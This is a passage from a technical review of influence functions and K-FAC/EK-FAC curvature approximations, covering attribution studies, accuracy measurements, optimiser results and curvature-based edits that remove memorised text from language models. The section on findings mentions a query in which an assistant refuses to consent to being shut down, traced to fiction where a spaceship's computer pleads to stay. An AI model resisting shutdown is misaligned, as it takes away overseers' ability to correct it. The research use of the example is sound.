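Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the PBRF, which they computed by direct optimisation. They measured the correlation between the two on 500 training examples, averaging over 10 measurements. They compared EK-FAC with a plain dot product of gradients and with LiSSA, an iterative method that approximates the inverse without factoring the curvature matrix. LiSSA often needs thousands of steps and must run again for every query.

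EK-FAC correlated better with the PBRF than the gradient dot product did, and about as well as LiSSA in far less time. This held for small networks trained on regression and image data and for the 810-million-parameter language model. These results are good evidence that the curvature matrix helps, and that factoring it lost little accuracy in these tests compared with LiSSA, the usual alternative.

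They did not run this comparison on the three larger models, where they found the most abstract patterns of influence. Even for the 810-million-parameter model, they could only approximate the PBRF, using many optimisation steps. The comparison would also miss an error that multiplied every score for a query by the same positive factor, because that would not change the correlation.

The sample of 500 examples is a further limitation. Researchers usually read only the highest-scoring sequences, and Grosse and colleagues analyzed the top 0.01% of a scan of about five million. A random sample of 500 would usually contain none of these. A good correlation on typical sequences therefore does not guarantee that the top of the ranking is accurate. Rare directions, where errors in the inverse can be largest, may matter most there.

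### Findings and suspicious sequences

On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. But no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries whose scores Grosse and colleagues plotted. On their scale, a score of 1 means adding one copy of the sequence would multiply the completion's probability by about 2.7. They conclude that the model learned these completions from many examples rather than a handful.

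The influential sequences became more abstract as the models grew. When the query was an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down, the top 20 sequences for the 810-million-parameter model all shared short runs of tokens with it but had little or no connection in meaning. For the largest model, the top sequence was a passage of fiction in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. Word order also mattered, since sequences had significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion.

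Some high-scoring sequences seemed unrelated to the query, and in many of these almost all the influence came from a few tokens. To measure this concentration, Grosse and colleagues divided the square root of the sum of the squared token scores by the sum of their absolute values. The ratio is 1 if one token has all the influence, 0.71 if two share it equally and 0.58 if three do. They marked sequences with a ratio above 2/3 as spurious and usually left them out of their examples.

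They could not tell whether these sequences reflected errors in the algorithm or real influence. If the approximation underestimates the curvature in a direction that only one token's gradient uses, the inverse makes that token's score too large, which could produce this pattern. But a real combination that is rare in the data would also have low curvature and a high score. Comparing EK-FAC with a more exact inverse on the same sequences could help distinguish the two explanations.

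### Later uses on language models

EK-FAC is now a common tool for tracing model behaviour to training data. *SocialHarmBench* (2025) uses it to look for the training data behind harmful answers. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) applies it to MLP layers and notes that K-FAC's uncorrected eigenvalues can be inaccurate.

In an early test on models of other families, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Usable XAI*, fine-tuned four models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on scientific abstracts. They gave each model the first three sentences of an abstract, then used EK-FAC to rank 100 abstracts, including the source, by their influence on the model's continuation. The source ranked in the top five in 64% to 81% of cases, compared with 5% for a random ranking. However, the source contained the prompt word for word, so a search for matching text would also have found it. Wu and colleagues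 consider EK-FAC the most scalable of the methods they review, but also the one with the strongest assumptions, which may not hold in practice.

Other results have been weaker. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that EK-FAC performed poorly on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and that repeated runs with the same settings sometimes gave different results. The paper's own method also performed poorly on this model, and with only 400 candidate training examples, few may have been relevant.

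Facts seem harder to trace than grammar. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues that used EK-FAC on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. For queries that only the model trained on those sentences answered correctly, they checked whether the sentences ranked among the most influential. When the construction was the one in "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained it. For facts, the best result was 35%, though many of the other sentences were relevant, such as those that mentioned only one of the two names in a fact.

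K-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods they compared. They did not use EK-FAC for their main results because correcting the eigenvalues gave no clear improvement. One possible reason is that they scale the scores to behave like cosine similarities. In the 60/40 example, this scaling gives every pair of the same type a score of 1 with either the exact matrix or K-FAC, so the correction would make no difference. They also apply K-FAC to compressed gradients, so their result may not carry over to Grosse and colleagues' method.

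Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used damped EK-FAC to find which sentences teach a model grammar. They scored a Wikipedia corpus for 15 grammatical phenomena, using five models of about 67 million parameters each. At most 34% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for any phenomenon contained the phenomenon itself, and for 14 of the 15 the share was below 19%. The other influential sentences often shared part of the phenomenon's structure, and retraining without them reduced accuracy more than removing similar sentences chosen at random did. Dai and colleagues interpret their scores through the PBRF, as a measure of how the trained model responds when a sentence is given more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of retraining.

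An influence score may miss the right document for reasons other than its curvature matrix. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents each one came from. In one task, the documents described new functions that always returned the same value. EK-FAC ranked the right document first for 70% of queries when each fact had one document, but when each fact had 50, only 45% of the 50 highest-ranked documents were the right ones. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the queries made EK-FAC's results worse.

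Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the gradients. Under the usual loss, a token's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. A token the model has learned to predict with probability 0.99 therefore counts a fiftieth as much as one at 0.5, even if it is the token that contains the fact. They removed this factor and averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. EK-FAC then found nearly all the right documents in the function task, and so did a plain gradient dot product, which uses no curvature matrix.

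This test does not show whether factoring the curvature matters for harder queries, because each invented function had its own new name and a simple keyword search also found the right documents reliably. Of K-FAC's two similarities, the one between activations could probably distinguish the functions by itself. A harder test would use facts that share the same activations and output gradients and differ only in which activations occur with which gradients.

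## How much the approximation costs in measurements

In the examples so far, factoring the curvature matrix loses anywhere from nothing to almost everything. Measuring how much it loses in a trained network requires comparison with the exact matrix, which researchers can compute only for very small networks. Hong and colleagues made this comparison for networks that classify 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. They also retrained the networks thousands of times to test whether more accurate curvature gives more accurate influence scores.

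### From the Hessian to K-FAC

Hong and colleagues start with the exact Hessian and simplify it in four steps until they reach K-FAC:

1. The Gauss-Newton matrix replaces the Hessian, which drops the second derivatives of the network's outputs.
2. The curvature between different layers becomes zero, which leaves one exact block per layer.
3. EK-FAC replaces each exact block, which drops the entries that link K-FAC's eigenvectors.
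4. K-FAC replaces EK-FAC, so products of averages take the place of the measured eigenvalues.

Comparing the exact blocks with EK-FAC measures how much wrong eigenvectors degrade the results, because EK-FAC already has the eigenvalues that bring it closest to each block. Comparing EK-FAC with K-FAC measures the further degradation from wrong eigenvalues. Together, the two comparisons measure the effect of losing the pairing between activations and output gradients.

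The networks have 1, 4 or 8 layers of 16 to 128 units and use tanh, a smooth nonlinear function. With ReLUs, which are piecewise linear, the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix would be equal within each layer.

Hong and colleagues measure the error of an approximate inverse Hessian by multiplying the gradient v of a training example by the approximate inverse and then by the exact Hessian. An exact inverse would return v. The error is the squared length of the difference between the result and v, divided by the squared length of v and averaged over the training examples.

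This measure penalizes underestimates of curvature far more than overestimates. In a direction with true curvature c and estimated curvature ĉ, the error is (c/ĉ − 1)². An estimate ten times too high gives an error of 0.81, and one ten times too low gives 81. In the 60/40 example, K-FAC's error is 0.44 on the larger group and 2.25 on the smaller one, for a weighted average of 1.17. The measure also leaves out any curvature that K-FAC wrongly adds in directions that no training gradient uses. In the example, 48% of K-FAC's curvature falls on two such idle weights, which would mislead anyone looking for mechanisms.

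### The linear data-modelling score

Hong and colleagues test the influence scores with the linear data-modelling score (LDS), which compares predictions with actual retraining. For each query, the procedure is:

1. Draw 100 random subsets, each containing half of the training images.
2. Train 50 networks on each subset, with different random seeds, and average their results on the query.
3. Predict each subset's result by adding up the influence scores of its images.
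4. Rank the subsets by predicted result and by actual result, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

An LDS of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. With four subsets, a ranking that swaps only the middle two scores 0.8. Each combination of depth, width and training time requires about 5,000 trained networks, because the randomness of training would otherwise hide the effect of the data.

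The LDS has the same two limitations as the correlation with the PBRF. A constant factor in the scores does not change it, and because each prediction is a sum over about 800 images, it may not reflect errors at the top of the ranking.

### Shares of the error and of the lost accuracy

More accurate curvature generally gave a higher LDS. The Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by the exact blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The gaps between methods narrowed as training approached convergence and widened with depth.

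The table shows how much each step from the Hessian to K-FAC contributed to the total increase in error and the total loss of LDS. The networks have 8 layers of 16 units, and an epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Step | Error, 10 epochs | Error, 100 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 100 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5% | 2.6% | 0.04% | 71.6% | 19.4% | 5.2% |
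| Gauss-Newton to exact blocks | 6.7% | 12.6% | 8.3% | 13.1% | 26.3% | 47.0% |
| Exact blocks to EK-FAC (eigenvectors) | 29.6% | 26.8% | 50.7% | −2.3% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC (eigenvalues) | 60.2% | 58.1% | 41.0% | 17.6% | 24.0% | 39.2% |

Factoring the blocks caused 85% to 92% of the error in these networks. Across all eight combinations of depth, width and training time, its share ranged from 71% to 93%. By this measure, factoring, which discards the pairing between activations and output gradients, is the most serious of K-FAC's approximations.

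At 10 and 100 epochs, wrong eigenvalues caused about twice as much error as wrong eigenvectors, but at 1,000 epochs wrong eigenvectors caused more. This does not fit the paper's abstract, which attributes most of the error and loss in influence scores to the eigenvalues. Wrong eigenvalues caused more than half of the error in five of the eight settings, and at most 46% of the LDS loss in any setting.

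The total error fell during training, and K-FAC's leading eigenvectors came to overlap more with those of the exact blocks. The eigenvectors' share of the error probably grew only because the eigenvalues improved faster. In deeper networks, however, K-FAC's eigenvectors overlapped less with the exact ones, and EK-FAC cannot correct this.

A step's share of the error poorly predicts its share of the LDS loss. At 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix caused 3.5% of the error but 71.6% of the LDS loss. (The paper's text calls the second figure percentage points, but the four figures add to 100, so they are shares.) At 1,000 epochs, wrong eigenvectors caused half of the error but less than a tenth of the LDS loss. At 10 epochs, EK-FAC had a slightly higher LDS than the exact blocks, though the results are quite uncertain early in training.

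The two measures probably diverge because they are sensitive to different mistakes. A few severe underestimates of curvature can account for most of the error, but they affect the LDS only if they change the order of the subsets. Overestimates can also change that order, even though they add little to the error. Factoring caused between 15% and 79% of the LDS loss across the eight settings, while its share of the error varied much less. The shares also depend on the order in which Hong and colleagues introduced the approximations, and at 1,000 epochs they are fractions of a small total, because all the methods had similar LDS values by then.

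### What these experiments leave open

Hong and colleagues used no damping, although nearly all practical influence scores do. Instead, they ignored every direction with an eigenvalue between −0.0001 and 0.0001 when inverting a matrix. They tried only this threshold, which could affect K-FAC more than the exact matrix. In the earlier examples, a mechanism active on a fraction p of inputs could have a curvature of p in the exact matrix but only p² in K-FAC. The threshold would remove such a mechanism from the exact matrix only if it is active on fewer than one input in 10,000, but from K-FAC if it is active on fewer than one in 100. Some of K-FAC's measured disadvantage may come from this cut-off, and damping would treat the same mechanisms differently.

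The networks were also tiny, and none were transformers or convolutional networks. The number of classes could matter too, since a language model predicts one of many thousands of tokens rather than one of ten digits. Hong and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the coupling between blocks of weights becomes relatively weaker as the number of classes grows, but only for networks with at most one hidden layer. In their own measurements, the coupling between layers grew strongly with depth.

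Felix Dangel found a mistake in an earlier version of the paper, according to its acknowledgements, so different figures quoted elsewhere may come from that version.

### Starting from EK-FAC and correcting it

Inverting the exact matrix directly is infeasible for larger networks, but an iterative solver can approach the right answer. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a solver called ASTRA that starts from EK-FAC's answer and gradually removes its errors.

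Let M be the damped Gauss-Newton matrix of the whole network and q the query gradient. An influence score needs x = M⁻¹q. Software can multiply M by a vector without storing M, so it can check how far a guess x is from satisfying Mx = q and then adjust the guess:

```
x  ←  x  +  α P⁻¹ (q − Mx)
```

Here α is a step size and P is EK-FAC's damped estimate of M. If P equaled M, one step with α = 1 would give the right answer from any starting point. When P is only approximate, the steps still converge to that answer if α is small enough.

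Suppose the true curvature in some direction is 0.001, EK-FAC's estimate is 0.002 and q has a component of 1. The correct answer is 1,000. EK-FAC gives 500, and further steps with α = 1 give 750 and then 875, halving the remaining error each time. Without P, the step size could not be much larger than 1 in a network whose largest curvature is just under 1, and 1,000 steps from zero would reach only 632. LiSSA takes its steps without P, so it can need thousands of them. In practice, LiSSA and ASTRA both estimate M from random batches of data, which requires smaller steps. ASTRA still usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

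Wang and colleagues compared EK-FAC and ASTRA on small regression networks, image classifiers and GPT-2, an early language model, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Computing the true effects for GPT-2 alone required fine-tuning 1,000 models. Both methods used the same damping, so any difference between their influence scores came from the accuracy of the inverse.

ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost all settings, typically around 0.5. Averaging the scores over several models trained with different random seeds often raised this to about 0.6, and helped ASTRA more than EK-FAC. The largest improvement was on ResNet-9, a convolutional image classifier, where ASTRA with averaging reached 0.6 and EK-FAC had 0.25.

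These gains show that EK-FAC's remaining errors matter for attribution, but not how much of the error comes from losing the pairing between activations and gradients, because ASTRA also restores the coupling between layers. In convolutional networks, it also avoids EK-FAC's further assumptions about positions in the image, which may explain much of the gain on ResNet-9. Even with an accurate inverse, the LDS is only 0.5 to 0.6, well short of 1. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as noise in the retraining results or the assumption that training has converged to a unique minimum.

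### Why small curvatures matter

Wang and colleagues also tested which directions in weight space the scores depend on. They recomputed the scores using only directions whose curvature, given by EK-FAC's eigenvalues, was above a threshold, and varied that threshold from 0.1 down to 0.00001. On two image data sets, leaving out the low-curvature directions lowered the LDS substantially.

This is a problem for factored curvature because rare mechanisms have low average curvature. The same problem affects solvers that stop early. Stopping after J steps of size α without P is roughly equivalent to adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. With a step size of 0.1 and 100 steps, the extra damping is 0.1, which is 1,000 times the damping of 0.0001 that Wang and colleagues used in this test. This extra damping would hide nearly all the differences between directions with curvature below 0.01.

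Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC matched LiSSA. If LiSSA was stopped before it converged in the low-curvature directions, that match does not show that EK-FAC was accurate there.

### Evidence from transformers

Several studies from 2026 use these methods on transformers, but their results concern how usable the scores are, not how far EK-FAC is from the exact matrix. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) describes trying several methods on about 600 million weights of an image-and-text model. Inverting the raw Hessian with an iterative solver failed because the matrix has negative eigenvalues, and the scores changed with the number of iterations. With the Gauss-Newton matrix, the scores came close to a rescaled dot product of gradients, which can happen when damping is much larger than the curvature. The study ultimately used EK-FAC, which suggests that EK-FAC is practical at this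 size, but it did not test the approximation's accuracy.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses EK-FAC to trace individual attention heads to their training data, and calls K-FAC's eigenvectors generally a good approximation. Hong and colleagues' results support this more for shallow networks than for deep ones. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* also fits EK-FAC to a head's query and key matrices together, which keeps some of the curvature between them that separate fits would drop.

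Sindlinger and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test of the lost pairing on language models, comparing K-FAC with a method called TrackStar on GPT-2-type models. TrackStar compresses each weight gradient and then averages the outer product of the compressed gradient with itself, so each activation stays paired with its output gradient. K-FAC was nevertheless better at finding relevant sentences for all four grammatical phenomena, while TrackStar was slightly better for facts. Comparing gradients without a curvature matrix was consistently the weakest method.

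Keeping the pairing therefore brought no consistent advantage in this test. But the methods also differ in other ways, since TrackStar includes query gradients in its curvature matrix. Sindlinger and colleagues also used only one random seed, and compressing the gradients may already have blurred the mechanisms that the pairing would distinguish.

### Why success in training is weak evidence

K-FAC often trains networks in fewer steps than standard optimisers. In *Gradient Descent on Neurons and its Link to Approximate Second-Order Optimization*, Benzing (2022) tested whether this is because K-FAC approximates the Fisher matrix well. He compared K-FAC with exact natural gradients, which are feasible to compute when the curvature comes from a small number of examples. If so, the exact version should do at least as well as K-FAC.

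On two small image data sets, K-FAC reached a training loss 10 to 20 times lower than updates using the full Fisher matrix. It also did better when both methods estimated the curvature from the same examples, and when the training set had only 1,000 images and the Fisher matrix was computed without sampling. Updates using the exact block for each layer also did worse than K-FAC, so ignoring the coupling between layers does not explain K-FAC's advantage.

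Benzing traces the advantage to damping. Optimisers that use K-FAC usually add a constant to each factor separately instead of adding one constant to the whole matrix:

```
(A + λ_A I) ⊗ (S + λ_S I)  =  A ⊗ S  +  λ_S (A ⊗ I)  +  λ_A (I ⊗ S)  +  λ_A λ_S I
```

Ordinary damping adds only the last term, and the two middle terms are typically much larger. Suppose λ_A and λ_S are both 0.1, and consider two directions that share an eigenvalue of 5 in A but have eigenvalues of 0.001 and 0.01 in S. Ordinary damping gives them curvatures of 0.015 and 0.06, a fourfold difference. Damping the factors separately gives 0.515 and 0.561, which differ by only 9%, so the gradient factor S has almost no effect on the update. With ordinary damping, K-FAC performed about as well as plain gradient descent.

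Benzing then removed S altogether. The resulting optimiser, FOOF, chooses the weight change that moves a layer's outputs as closely as possible along their gradients. This is a least-squares problem, and its solution multiplies the ordinary weight gradient by (A + λI)⁻¹. FOOF usually matched or outperformed K-FAC, although K-FAC did slightly better on one set of tasks. Benzing concludes that K-FAC works because it resembles FOOF. The experiments measured training loss and did not test attribution.

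In *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning*, Zhang, Moniri and colleagues (2025) attribute the benefit to the features that a network learns. They analyse two simple learning problems in which some input directions vary much more than others. Plain gradient descent learns useful features slowly in one problem and fails to learn them in the other. A variant of K-FAC corrects both shortcomings. In their experiments, full second-order methods did much worse than K-FAC, as Benzing had also found.

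A single linear layer shows why the activation factor A helps. With squared loss, the average weight gradient is (W − W*)A, where W* is the correct weight matrix. If two uncorrelated inputs have variances of 1 and 0.01, equal errors in their weights produce a gradient 100 times smaller for the second input. Multiplying the gradient by A⁻¹ leaves W − W*, so both errors shrink at the same rate. This benefit does not depend on S or on the pairing. One of Zhang and colleagues' two problems uses a linear network with squared loss, where K-FAC's independence assumption holds exactly within each layer. K-FAC's success on that problem therefore cannot test the assumption.

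An optimiser can use a poor estimate of the Fisher matrix because any matrix with only positive eigenvalues turns the gradient into a direction that lowers the loss, provided the step is small enough. Influence scores use the estimated curvatures themselves, and Hong and colleagues and Wang and colleagues generally found that a more accurate matrix gave better results. FOOF often trains networks better than K-FAC does, but its matrix A ⊗ I would be useless for interpreting a layer's outputs because it assigns the same curvature to every output direction.

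Damping that helps an optimiser can distort an influence score. The PBRF's damping penalises weight changes equally in every direction, but damping the factors separately, as an optimiser does, would penalise changes in some directions much more than in others. In the example above, the curvature in the first direction would be 0.515 instead of 0.015, which would shrink that direction's contribution to the score by a factor of about 34.

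## Reading mechanisms from averaged curvature

Influence scores use the curvature matrix to compare the gradients of two texts, but interpretability researchers have also looked for structure in the matrix itself. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire used K-FAC to sort a language model's weights by curvature. When they removed the flattest part, the model could no longer recite most of the text it had memorised, but its scores on logical reasoning barely changed. This procedure uses no gradients from individual texts after the averaging, so it doesn't recover the pairing of activations and gradients that K-FAC discards.

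### How the edit works

Merullo and colleagues edited OLMo-2, a language model with public training data, mainly in its version with 7 billion parameters. Each of its 32 layers contains a gated MLP with three weight matrices. The procedure for one matrix W is:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model and compute A and S, with sampled labels and each token as a separate example.
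2. Find the eigenvectors vⱼ of A, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and the eigenvectors uᵢ of S, with eigenvalues λᵢ.
3. Write W as a sum of the weight patterns uᵢvⱼᵀ, each multiplied by a coefficient Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
4. Rank the patterns by λᵢμⱼ, which is K-FAC's estimate of the curvature along each one.
5. Keep patterns from the top of the ranking until their curvatures add up to a chosen share of the total, and set all other coefficients to zero.

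For example, if A has eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.2 and S has 0.7 and 0.3, the four products are 0.56, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.06. Keeping 60% of the total means keeping the first two patterns, because the first alone accounts for only 56%. Merullo and colleagues tried shares from 60% to 90% in sets of up to three layers. For the gate and up matrices of layers 23, 24 and 25, they chose 60%, the strongest edit they tried.

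The ranking ignores the size of the coefficients. Removing a pattern moves the weights by Cᵢⱼ, which K-FAC estimates would change the model's predictions by about ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ². A pattern with a curvature of 0.01 and a coefficient of 10 would change them by 0.5, and one with a curvature of 0.1 and a coefficient of 1 by 0.05, yet the edit removes the first before the second. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a third-party project to reproduce the edit, proposes ranking by λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ² instead, but it gives no results.

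### Recitation

Merullo and colleagues tested recitation in two ways. They gave the model 64 tokens of a memorised training passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also gave it 512 famous historical quotations without their last 8 tokens. For comparison, they applied two other edits, BalancedSubnet and truncated singular value decomposition (SVD). BalancedSubnet is a supervised method that uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to switch off. Truncated SVD keeps only the largest rank-one terms of the weight matrix and uses no activations or gradients.

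| Edit to the 7B model | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations completed exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts text, so the K-FAC edit made the model's predictions moderately worse. The edit suppressed far more of the quotations than BalancedSubnet did, which had learned only from training passages.

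Plain SVD did almost as well. It left 1.4 percentage points more of the quotations intact (about seven) and was slightly better on the other two measures. The 7B results therefore give little reason to credit curvature in particular. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a matrix's largest singular vectors may line up with its high-curvature directions, but they did not test this. The curvature basis did help on the 1-billion-parameter model, where 27.7% of quotations survived the K-FAC edit, compared with 39.6% for SVD.

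Exact recitation is also easy to disrupt. If an edit left each token correct 93% of the time, independently of the others, the model would get 48 tokens in a row right only 3% of the time. Fairly general damage can therefore cause a large fall in exact recitation, so we need the other tasks to tell whether the edit was selective.

Computing the ranking requires no examples of memorised text, but choosing the layers did require them. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a shorter explanation of the work, says that known memorised passages were also used to decide how much to remove, and describes the edit as potentially heavy-handed.

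### Other tasks and images

The edit affected some abilities much more than others:

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the K-FAC-edited model reproduced the original model's reasoning exactly, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. On a harder set of exam questions, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score rose from 26.1% to 26.3%. BalancedSubnet damaged arithmetic much less. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the original model scored 67.5%, the model edited with BalancedSubnet scored 61.0%, and the K-FAC-edited model scored 44.7%.

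Some of the reasoning scores had little room to fall. Three tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark, require the model to keep track of shuffled objects. The original model scored 35%, 20% and 15% with three, five and seven objects, which is close to guessing. The result is more convincing for Boolean expressions, where the score rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

Merullo and colleagues also trained a vision transformer on photographs, 10% of which had random labels. The edit reduced the share of those images for which the model gave the random label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share for which it gave the correct label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, nearly half the way to the 77.2% of a model trained without random labels. SVD suppressed the random labels equally well, but the model then gave the correct label for only 58.9% of the mislabeled images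 and was 67.8% accurate on new ones. The curvature basis therefore had a clearer advantage here than on the 7B language model.

### Sharp one by one, flat on average

Merullo and colleagues argue that the loss on a memorised example is sharply curved because a small change to the weights that store it stops the model from reciting it. In their explanation, different memorised examples use different directions in the weights, so each of those directions looks flat when curvature is averaged over many examples, while directions that many inputs share stay sharp. Removing the flat directions therefore removes mostly memorised material.

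The most direct earlier evidence for the sharpness of memorised examples concerns curvature with respect to the model's inputs, such as the pixels of an image, rather than its weights. Merullo and colleagues consider this difference unimportant for their argument, but the two curvatures can differ. For example, a logistic unit with weights (3, 1) has a weighted sum of 3 for both the input (1, 0) and the input (0, 3), so it predicts "yes" with probability 0.953 each time. The total curvature with respect to the input is 0.45 in both cases, but with respect to the weights it is 0.045 for the first input and 0.41 for the second.

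Input curvature is not always a good sign of memorisation either. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that input curvature can show when in training an image generator has begun to memorise, but does not track the copy count of individual images.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, provide some evidence on whether memorised examples use different directions. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They also trained one classifier to memorise 500 images of random noise with random labels, and another to memorise wrong labels on 10% of the photographs. They then computed the Fisher matrix for a single memorised image and removed its nine sharpest directions from the weights.

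Doing this for a mislabelled photograph had little effect on the others, and the model still gave 99.8% of the mislabelled photographs their memorised labels. Doing it for a noise image lowered accuracy on the noise images from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on ordinary training photographs stayed at 100%. The noise images therefore shared some directions. It is unknown whether memorised passages in a language model behave more like the mislabelled photographs or the noise images.

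### Dilution rather than cancellation

As noted earlier, averaging dilutes the sharp directions of individual examples. Merullo and colleagues suggest that these directions cancel, but only the off-diagonal entries of the curvature matrix can do so. Suppose 1,000 examples each have a curvature of 100 along a direction of their own and none along the others. The average curvature along each direction is 100/1,000 = 0.1, and these averages still sum to 100 over the 1,000 directions. For an example of cancelling, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) contribute off-diagonal entries of 1 and −1, which average to zero, but both contribute 1 to each diagonal entry.

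Dilution makes a weaker prediction than cancellation, which would make memorised directions flat however sharp each example was. Under dilution, a direction's rank depends on its sharpness times its frequency. A shared mechanism with a curvature of 1 on 5% of inputs averages 0.05, below the memorised directions at 0.1. The edit can separate memorised directions from shared ones only if the memorised ones are rarer by a larger factor than they are sharper.

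Nor does a low average mean that only a few examples depend on a direction, although Goodfire's explanation makes this inference. An average of 0.1 could come from a curvature of 100 on one input in 1,000, or from 0.1 on every input. Bernstein and colleagues distinguish these cases with a participation ratio. If cᵢ is the curvature that example i contributes along an eigenvector, the ratio for n examples is

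```
(Σᵢ cᵢ)²  /  (n Σᵢ cᵢ²)
```

This is 0.001 in the first case and 1 in the second. In the first layer of the classifier that memorised noise images, the ratio fell about tenfold from the sharpest eigenvectors to the flattest. Ordinary photographs contributed most of the curvature along the sharpest eigenvectors, and noise images contributed most along the flattest, as the explanation predicts.

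The pattern did not appear with mislabelled photographs. Correctly and incorrectly labelled images contributed in the same ratio at every level of curvature. Keeping only the sharpest directions of that layer still suppressed the wrong labels more than the right ones. Merullo and colleagues' vision experiment also used random labels, so its success does not establish that the low-curvature directions are specific to the memorised examples.

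### Does the factoring error help?

K-FAC multiplies a rare mechanism's curvature by its frequency twice instead of once, which could make the edit more effective than exact curvature would. Compare a memorised passage that matters on one input in 1,000, with a curvature of 100 there, and a shared mechanism active on half of all inputs, with a curvature of 0.1 on each. If no other mechanism uses their directions, the averages are:

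| | Exact | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised passage | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Shared mechanism | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The passage ranks above the shared mechanism under the exact matrix but far below it under K-FAC. An edit based on K-FAC would remove the passage first, so K-FAC would be better for removing memorised text here, even though it estimates the curvature less accurately.

Bernstein and colleagues show that memorised material can separate without this error. They repeated the projection with the exact Fisher matrix for each layer. When they kept the 45 or so sharpest directions in the first layer of the noise-image classifier, accuracy on photographs was close to its maximum, but the model classified fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly. There was no separation in the last layer.

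They found a similar effect in a small transformer that had to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. Late in training, the model had memorised the rules in its training set and become worse at new ones. Keeping only the sharpest directions of one MLP closed about half the gap between the model's performance on new rules and its earlier best. The same edit to any other layer made the model worse on both the training rules and new ones.

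The separation also depended on which data went into the average. In a late layer of the classifier with wrong labels, the separation was clear when Bernstein and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix from correctly labelled images only, and weaker when they included the mislabelled ones. When they ranked directions across the whole network, the separation disappeared if they included the mislabelled images.

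This matters for the language-model experiment because 20 million tokens are a tiny part of OLMo-2's training text. A memorised passage probably does not appear in the sample unless it occurs many times in the training data. If it is absent, the directions that store it get their curvature only from other text, so both the exact and the K-FAC averages may look more like the cleaner case in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment.

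EK-FAC would test more directly whether the factoring error helps. It would use the same patterns uᵢvⱼᵀ and coefficients, but rank the patterns by their measured average squared gradients. If recitation then fell less for the same rise in perplexity, K-FAC's double penalty on rare mechanisms would be part of the reason the edit works. In the 60/40 example, K-FAC's ranking would discard a working mechanism before the two idle weights, while EK-FAC's would not.

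The appendices of *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* do not include this comparison, and later studies have done similar work without making it. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) remeasures the eigenvalues as EK-FAC does, but uses them for a different edit, which removes chosen knowledge while limiting changes on text the model should still handle well.

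Other methods use K-FAC's products in the opposite way. *CrispEdit* (2026) confines new edits to patterns with low products to minimize disruption to the model's existing abilities. *CurvDelta* (2026) uses only patterns that combine a low-eigenvalue direction of A with a low-eigenvalue direction of S. A rare mechanism tends to have this form because both its activations and its output gradients are rare.

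In the 60/40 example, a method that takes the lower direction from each factor would choose the second mechanism and avoid the two idle weights. K-FAC's curvature for that mechanism is 0.16, which implies that a change of length one would alter the predictions by 0.08. The exact curvature is 0.4, so the real change is 0.2. Changing the idle weights would not have altered the predictions at all. The guarantees of such methods hold for K-FAC's matrix but may fail for the model's rarest abilities.

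### Does confidence explain it?

Fisher curvature also shrinks when a model is confident. With two labels, it is scaled by p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99. A model that recites 48 tokens without error probably predicts most of them confidently, so the weights that store the passage can have low curvature even on the passage itself.

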